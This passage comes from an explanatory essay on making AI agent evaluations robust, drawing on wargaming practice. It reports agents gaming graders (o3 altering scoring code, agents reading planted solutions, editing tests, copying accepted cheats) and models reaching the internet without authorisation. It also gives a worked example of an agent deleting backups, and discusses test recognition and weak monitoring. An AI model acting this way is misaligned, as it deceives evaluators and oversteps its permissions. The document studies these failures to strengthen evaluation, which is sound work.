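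Running an agent like this before releasing a benchmark takes almost no effort. Dan and colleagues confirmed that an empty patch failed every task in their repaired set and the human fix passed every task.

Zhu and colleagues turned such checks into a list and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, the grader's verdict did not reliably show whether the agent had completed the task. They also used the list to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in software. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in a log without checking that the command had taken effect, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. They found another fault because agents succeeded suspiciously often at one kind of attack in trial runs, and fixing it lowered success rates by 10 per cent.

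### Scoring code that an agent can alter

Some agents interfere with the grader itself. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for graphics chips. The scoring code timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3's program found and returned the answer that the scoring code had already calculated. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

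METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in over 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because agents could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also be harder.

On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores and read those runs. Many HCAST tasks are simply pass or fail, so an exploit doesn't stand out, and METR had another language model search the transcripts instead. It compared the two methods on runs by an older model. The score check found three cases and the language model found four, with two cases in common. Biologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

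3 × 4 / 2 = 6

The two methods found five cases between them, so this suggests that both missed a sixth. The true total could be higher, because the counts are very small and both methods may miss the same subtle exploits.

METR excludes the successful exploits it finds from its reported scores. For training, it suggests patching the scoring code rather than punishing the model, much as the StarCraft researchers changed their environment instead of adding a penalty. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tried to prevent exploits by attacking its own graders during development. Its grader also stops all of the agent's programs before it calculates the score.

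Successful cheating was rarer in CAISI's tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts with a tool that uses several language models to rate each run. People confirmed every successful case.

| Test | What agents did | Runs passed by cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
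| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

CAISI notes that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, several models edited the test files, but the grader restores those files before running them. A low rate of successful cheating may therefore reflect a well-protected grader rather than an agent that doesn't try to cheat. The 4.8 per cent rate on CVE-Bench came largely from a few tasks with loopholes that several models found.

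### Whether instructions against cheating work

METR tried adding instructions to a task on which o3 usually cheated. In 20 runs with the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat 80 per cent of the time. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), which reproduces part of the results, shows that the rate was 95 per cent when o3 was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, that increase could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly did not solve the problem. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

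Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain this. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

Newer models seem to respond better to instructions. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put the solution and tests in a folder where agents could find them, and recorded every access. They ran five models on 89 tasks with increasingly specific instructions. The table shows how often each model opened the files.

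| Model | No instruction | Avoid any unintended shortcut | Avoid an unnamed information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

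For four of the five models, a general warning roughly halved the rate and a specific one nearly eliminated it. But evaluators can give a specific warning only about a loophole they already know about, and they could close that loophole instead. Roth and colleagues therefore regard the general warning as the most realistic test.

Opening the folder is not clearly cheating when the instructions don't mention it. In one run, Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. Explicit rules leave less doubt, but they can have loopholes. GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that the ban covered reading the files but not running them, which a wargamer would call unsportsmanlike.

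CAISI now tells agents exactly which shortcuts will count as failures, and recommends that evaluators check transcripts to enforce such rules. An unenforced rule puts the models that obey it at a disadvantage.

### How accepted cheats spread between agents

Agents can also learn from a grader's verdicts which false solutions it accepts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session as one agent. Every agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass all the tests. Agents were instructed not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

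Most of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. The grader labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the grader had accepted | 94% |
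| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. But Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and they copied it far more often when it was labeled "accepted".

Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents may treat acceptance as permission to cheat. When the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without having seen a cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such statement. The second is that seeing a cheat shows agents how to do it, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no author or label raised the number who cheated from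 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and no submission carried a label. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because Vaid did not choose which agents had cheating neighbours after the first round. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

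Warnings from honest agents helped most before the grader had accepted a cheat. Among agents that saw a cheat and the same warning, 20 per cent cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent when the grader had accepted it.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in all of them. But Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test.

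If agents can see each other's graded work, *f* can rise during an evaluation, because one false pass makes others more likely. Vaid recommends labelling work "accepted" only after it has passed hidden tests.

### Whether cheating carries over to other conduct

Vaid also gave agents a new problem and an empty file after they had seen an accepted cheat. When the conversation continued, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the effect therefore disappeared without the earlier conversation, as we would expect when the model itself hasn't changed.

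Training changes the model, so its effects can last. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. o3's attempts to cheat there are evidence of a habit learned earlier, probably in training environments where exploits earned reward.

Experiments suggest that such habits can spread. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* cites *School of Reward Hacks*, in which further training on examples of reward hacking led models to misbehave in other ways. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that some models that learned to exploit their training tasks also became more likely to deceive people or sabotage work. These experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, where developers try to remove exploits and also train models to behave well.

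*Why models task game* reports that released models that behave badly on one task tend to do so on others. This might reflect a general tendency to cut corners, or just the priorities of the companies that trained them. But Roth and colleagues found that the ranking of models by how often they cheat can reverse between tests. Of four models they ran on three benchmarks, GLM-5.2 opened the planted solutions most often, yet cheated least on ImpossibleBench, the source of Vaid's faulty problems. All four cheated on at least 78 per cent of the ImpossibleBench tasks and on no more than 2 per cent of those in the third benchmark, EvilGenie.

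## Which wargaming checks carry over to agent evaluations

The table compares ten cases in which an artifact shaped how people or agents played.

| Case | Artifact | Strategy it favoured | How people noticed | Correction | Cost of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVTAG | Turns shorten when missiles approach | Keep radars off until the turn length changes | Not recorded | Not recorded | – |
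| War-college game using RSAS | Old code makes aircraft weak at night | Fly by day | Air commanders complained | Not recorded | – |
| Traveller tournaments | Winning fleets return to full strength each round | Many cheap ships | Opponents lost to the fleet | Bans on other tactics | New loopholes, and little time for entrants to redesign |
| AlphaDogfight Trials | The gun works from any angle and nobody collides | Head-on attacks | Pilots watched the fights | Safety limits and live flights | Nine months for 21 flights |
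| StarCraft teamwork test | The built-in AI takes over outside the area | Leave the area | Researchers watched battles | New boundary logic | Not reported |
| Learned model of Doom | Monsters sometimes never fire | Movements that prevent fireballs | Researchers compared it with the actual game | More randomness | Worse learning when they added too much |
| Millennium Challenge 2002 | The fleet is near the shore with its defences off | A sudden mass attack | The navy complained | Refloated ships and a scripted Red | Blue's later wins proved little |
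| Payne's nuclear crises | Only territory counts | Escalate further than the opponent | The published rules show it | None so far | – |
| Vending-Bench | Refused customers keep buying | Refuse refunds | Andon Labs examined the runs | A separate trial in a real shop | Free goods and sales at a loss |
| SWE-bench family | The version history contains the fix | Look up the fix | Users saw agents doing it | Delete the later history | Time to clean and recheck the tasks |

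Scores rarely revealed an exploit, because exploits produce high scores. Exploits usually came to light when somebody complained, watched the play or tried the strategy in a more realistic setting. Most of the cheaper corrections blocked only one way of exploiting the simulator. The test flights and the real shop cost far more, but they exposed problems that could not have appeared in the simulators.

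### Players who hold back

A control cell can leave a lot unsaid because most human players understand what a game is for. Weuve and colleagues borrow the term "lusory attitude" for a group's willingness to accept the rules' limits. Custom also restrains players, as it did most officials in the Cold War nuclear games, though the NAVTAG officer shows that such restraint is inconsistent.

An agent trained only by reinforcement learning lacks the customs that guide human players. Heron's dogfighting agent could not learn the 500-foot rule because nothing in its simulator represented it. Language models fall between the two. Their training data includes a great deal about how people ought to behave, yet the general warning that Roth and colleagues tried reduced shortcuts in most models but did not eliminate them in any.

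Evaluators can't rely on agents to follow unwritten rules. If a test depends on such a rule, evaluators can build it into the environment, or measure how often agents break it and report that separately. Wargaming checks assume that players mostly refrain from exploiting gaps in the rules, so each check needs some adapting for agents.

### Reviewing an evaluation part by part

The nearest counterpart to Game Element Analysis is a list of criteria for benchmarks, like the one by Zhu and colleagues. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) examines which criteria an AI system can help check by reading transcripts. For example, evaluators almost always need transcripts to confirm that an agent's tools kept working throughout a run. Transcripts can also show an agent reading the answers, or listing every possible answer in the hope that the grader will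 find the right one.

Infrastructure is one of the elements on the wargamers' list, and it deserves as much attention in AI tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A reviewer going through the list would have had a reason to test the connection, which takes a single command from inside the environment.

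Two of the elements carry over badly. One is the audience, which for a language model is its evaluators. Designers can't easily find out how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Wargaming also checks the objective. Weuve and colleagues require it to be "gameable", meaning that a game can realistically meet it. A developer may want to know whether a model would try to escape human control, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring this. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests for it. A benchmark could satisfy every item on a checklist and still not show whether a model would try to escape.

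### Logging assumptions without an umpire

For an agent evaluation, the equivalent of an umpire's assumption log is a record of the tools, internet access, instructions and software versions that the evaluators used.

Scores can be hard to compare when this record is incomplete. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, then learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they were running it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which set-up to use. CAISI now recommends that benchmark developers publish what an agent may use and which rules its instructions should contain.

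Writing the rules down also exposes bad rules. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench had banned agents from looking up "any additional information" about the security flaw they had to exploit. But human researchers would often download the program's source code to study it, which CAISI considered reasonable. The new rule lets agents look up the source code but not detailed analyses of the flaw. More precise instructions also reduced false alarms when AI reviewers searched the transcripts for cheating.

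The analogy with wargaming fails when an agent does something new. A wargame umpire who lets a brigade cross a river makes a decision and could record it. An automated grader applies its usual test, so the new move passes or fails without anyone ruling on it, perhaps in thousands of runs.

Evaluators can restore the umpire's role by reviewing transcripts after the runs. CAISI suggests discarding the offending runs by hand if violations are rare, and having a language model check every run as part of the scoring if they are common. But this also brings back the umpire's errors, including the inconsistent rulings that Epstein measured.

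### Hostile testing with more than one model

Before using a grader, AI developers can have agents attack it, as a hostile play-tester attacks a wargame. Results from CAISI suggest using several models for this, including weak ones. One CVE-Bench task required an attack that would send a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o, an old model by then, sent random data until the server stopped responding. The grader accepted this, so a test with GPT-4o alone would have exposed the loophole.

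On the Cybench hacking puzzles, CAISI caught only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest models it had tested, using answers from the internet. The loophole had been open to the older models too. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the hostile testing whenever a stronger model arrives. They can also learn where to look from failed attempts. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried to guess the secret answer to at least one puzzle without solving it. None succeeded, but a puzzle with an easily guessed answer would be vulnerable.

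Wargame testers and players are usually of similar ability, but a model under evaluation may be stronger than anything the evaluation's designers had for testing. If their tests found no exploits, that may show only that weaker agents couldn't find any. Agents are cheap to run, though, so one can make thousands of attempts and leave a transcript of each, while a human tester may get through the game only twice.

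### Asking a model for its reasons

Wargamers need debriefs because much of a game happens in the players' heads. An agent's transcript seems to solve this problem, because it often includes pages of the model's reasoning. Some of it is revealing, such as Claude Fable 5's reasons for skipping a payment.

A model's written reasons may not be what produced its actions. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a program that uses one language model to look for faults in another's reasoning, such as contradictions, unexplained reversals and perfunctory arguments. The program is instructed not to judge whether the reasoning is factually correct or make claims about the model's internal processes. It could therefore flag an agent that argues for one action and takes another, but it would not flag a false account that is coherent.

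The choice of reviewer also matters, as the researchers found when they tried three models as the scanner. They then used the same scanner for every model they compared. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scanner may still have blind spots.

Evaluators can also restart an agent from the moment before a suspicious move and change one thing. Wargamers can't do this with human players, who would remember the first attempt. If an agent says it opened the answer file to check the format, evaluators can state the format in the agent's instructions and see whether it still opens the file. They would learn more from running this test 50 times than from asking the agent for its reasons 50 times.

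### Varying assumptions over hundreds of runs

CSIS played its base scenario three times, which could not establish more than a rough tendency. AI evaluators can usually afford far more runs. If a model passes 62 per cent of 400 runs with internet access and 55 per cent of 400 without it, the gap is 7 percentage points and its standard error is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

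Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 20. With three runs of each version, nobody could detect it.

Varying one assumption has already proved useful. Comparing SWE-Bench Pro scores with and without the later version history let evaluators measure the effect of copied fixes, which had only been suspected. A developer who ran only one of the nuclear-crisis tests could easily have mistaken the effect of its rules for a fixed trait of GPT-5.2.

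But 400 runs of one model share the same training and most of the same habits, so they precisely measure a single player, rather than a range of players as 400 teams of officers would. Testing several models helps, although models trained on similar text may share habits too. More runs also can't correct an assumption that is the same in every run, which was the problem with CSIS's precalculated missile strike.

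### What METR could and could not confirm

Outside organisations have started to review AI developers' safety claims, much as peer review boards review wargames. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July.

Anthropic argued in part that its tests would probably have revealed any severe and pervasive problem. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were not confident of this. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples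 that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This conclusion is much less reassuring than agreement with the headline might suggest. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to do serious harm, we need a new argument for a more capable model. METR (2026) had raised a related concern in March, mainly questioning how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was, since the model might have behaved better when it recognised a test.

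The October review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions. Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators.

When evaluators get more access to confidential evidence, the public can end up able to check less of their work. METR saw a good deal of confidential evidence about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. It also listed the important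 evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, which is more than Joint Forces Command offered after Millennium Challenge, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer starts. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three of the four incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that its search had missed, which contained the fourth incident.

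Wargame reviewers can compare a game with some experience of real war, but nobody has similar experience of an AI system trying to take control. Two competent reviewers could therefore read the same evidence and disagree about how reassuring it is. Developers would still benefit from a wargaming rule described by Downes-Martin and colleagues, who say that an event is a wargame only if Blue can lose. Before running a safety test, a developer could state which results would stop it from releasing the model.

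### Keeping the first score

Evaluators who correct a score can keep the original score and its transcripts, as wargame organisers can keep the original result when they overrule it. When users found that SWE-bench agents could read later commits in a repository's history, the benchmark's public collection of past runs let other people estimate how much this had affected the leaderboard. Without those records, they would have had to rerun old agents, some of which may no longer have been available.

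Anthropic's records were useful in the same way, because they let the company examine the January run behind the incident it discovered in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious as the four already known.

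Reviewers can preserve their own judgements too. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, so METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with appendices on the differences.

Publishing transcripts can spoil a benchmark for everyone if the solutions end up in a model's training data. Wargame records usually don't carry this risk. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative part of the benchmark and keeping the rest private. Evaluators who can't share any can still publish their settings and explain how they searched for cheating.

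### How evaluators read transcripts

Most of these checks require someone to read the agent's transcripts. A pass rate leaves out a lot, even if every pass is legitimate. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by the UK AI Security Institute, points out that it doesn't show whether a little more engineering would let the agent solve many more tasks.

CAISI used AI reviewers because it had tested too many models for people to read everything. It advises starting with overzealous reviewers, which might, for example, flag every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the known one. People then read the flagged cases and refine the reviewers' instructions.

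The arithmetic explains why evaluators accept so many false alarms at first. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 runs contain an exploit, and that an AI reviewer flags 90 per cent of exploits and 4 per cent of other runs:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 50 | 45 |
| Other runs | 9,950 | 398 |
| Total | 10,000 | 443 |

Nine out of ten flags are false alarms. Even so, people have to read only 443 transcripts instead of 10,000, and they find 45 of the 50 exploits. A stricter reviewer would save them time but might miss more exploits.

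CAISI improved the reviewers by telling them whether the run had passed and what the intended solution was, and by giving them examples of behaviour that should and should not count. Using several models as reviewers made the result less dependent on one model's mistakes, and their disagreements often revealed an unclear rule. CAISI also had the reviewers cite message numbers so that people could find the relevant passage quickly, and kept the human verdicts to test later versions of the reviewers.

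According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI contributed some of this advice to a joint paper with the UK institute and other evaluators. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) covers the whole process, from preparing the records to checking the reviewer's accuracy. In one example, the reviewer model sorts runs into four grades, from an earnest attempt at the task to a persistent refusal. The model is tested on ten transcripts, then twenty, before a larger search. The paper also recommends splitting long transcripts.

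Long runs are becoming hard to review, particularly when an agent hands work to other agents. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that reconstructs the activity of an agent and its helpers from the logs, but the tool can only use what the evaluators recorded. If they kept the main agent's messages and discarded a helper's, nobody can later find out whether the helper copied the answer.

### An audit of 400 runs

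Suppose an agent has to free enough disk space on a simulated server for a stalled job to finish. The grader passes 248 of 400 runs, a score of 62 per cent. Reviewers read 150 of the passing transcripts, chosen at random. In 18 of them, the agent created the file that marks the job as finished, although the job had never run.

share of passes that are exploits = 18 / 150 = 0.12

corrected score = 0.62 × (1 − 0.12) = 0.546, or about 55 per cent

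A different 150 transcripts might have contained 14 exploits or 22. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent range is:

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 150) = 0.12 ± 0.052

Exploits therefore make up roughly 7 to 17 per cent of passes, and the corrected score is between about 51 and 58 per cent. This formula treats the 150 reviewed passes as a sample from a very large number of passes. For these 400 runs alone, the range narrows to about 53 to 57 per cent, because the reviewers have read most of the passes. Another model that scored 58 per cent without exploits would have ranked below this one before the audit and would probably rank above it now.

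Reviewers can also miss exploits. If they catch only 80 per cent of the exploits they read, the true share is 15 per cent and the score falls to about 53. An audit that reads only passing runs can never raise a score, because it misses correct solutions that the grader rejected. If the grader had wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the 152 failures, correcting that would add nearly 4 points. The repairs to SWE-Bench Pro showed that overly strict graders are common, so an audit should include some failed runs.

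A random sample of all runs is better for discovering whether an unknown exploit exists. If it occurs in 2 per cent of a large set of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 150 is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95

Rarer exploits need much more reading.

| Share of runs with the exploit | Chance of seeing it in 150 runs | Runs to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
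| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |

CAISI's confirmed cases of agents looking up later code on SWE-bench Verified occurred in about one run in a thousand, which puts them in the bottom row of the table. Most evaluators could not realistically find such cases by hand. The table's figures are also optimistic for unfamiliar exploits, which a reader may not recognise on sight.

### Adding one missing consequence

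The reviewers also notice that in many runs they had counted as honest, the agent made space by deleting the server's backups. The simulator stops when the job finishes, so nobody ever needs a backup. Reading more transcripts will not show how much the score depends on this.

The evaluators first fix the check for a finished job and run the agent another 400 times. Then they add one consequence. After the job finishes, the disk fails, and the run passes only if the server can recover from its backups. The instructions now mention that the server must remain recoverable. The results might look like this:

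| Strategy | Runs without disk failure | Passed | Runs with disk failure | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 150 | 95 | 20 | 0 |
| Clear temporary files | 250 | 125 | 380 | 205 |
| Total | 400 | 220 (55%) | 400 | 205 (51%) |

The score falls by only 4 points, which could easily be chance, so comparing scores alone could hide the effect of the missing disk failure. In the first set of runs, the agent destroyed the backups in 95 of the 220 passes, and in the second set it did so in none. Deleting backups was an exploit, since it worked 63 per cent of the time when the simulator left out the disk failure and never when it included it. The agent could also do nearly as well without the exploit.

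The new sentence in the instructions may explain much of the change, so the evaluators should also run a version with the sentence and no disk failure. They could also run one with the disk failure but no sentence. If the agent deleted backups as often in that version as it did at first, and cleared files with the same success, it would pass only 125 of 400 runs, or 31 per cent. That figure would be the better guide for an employer who might forget to mention the backups.
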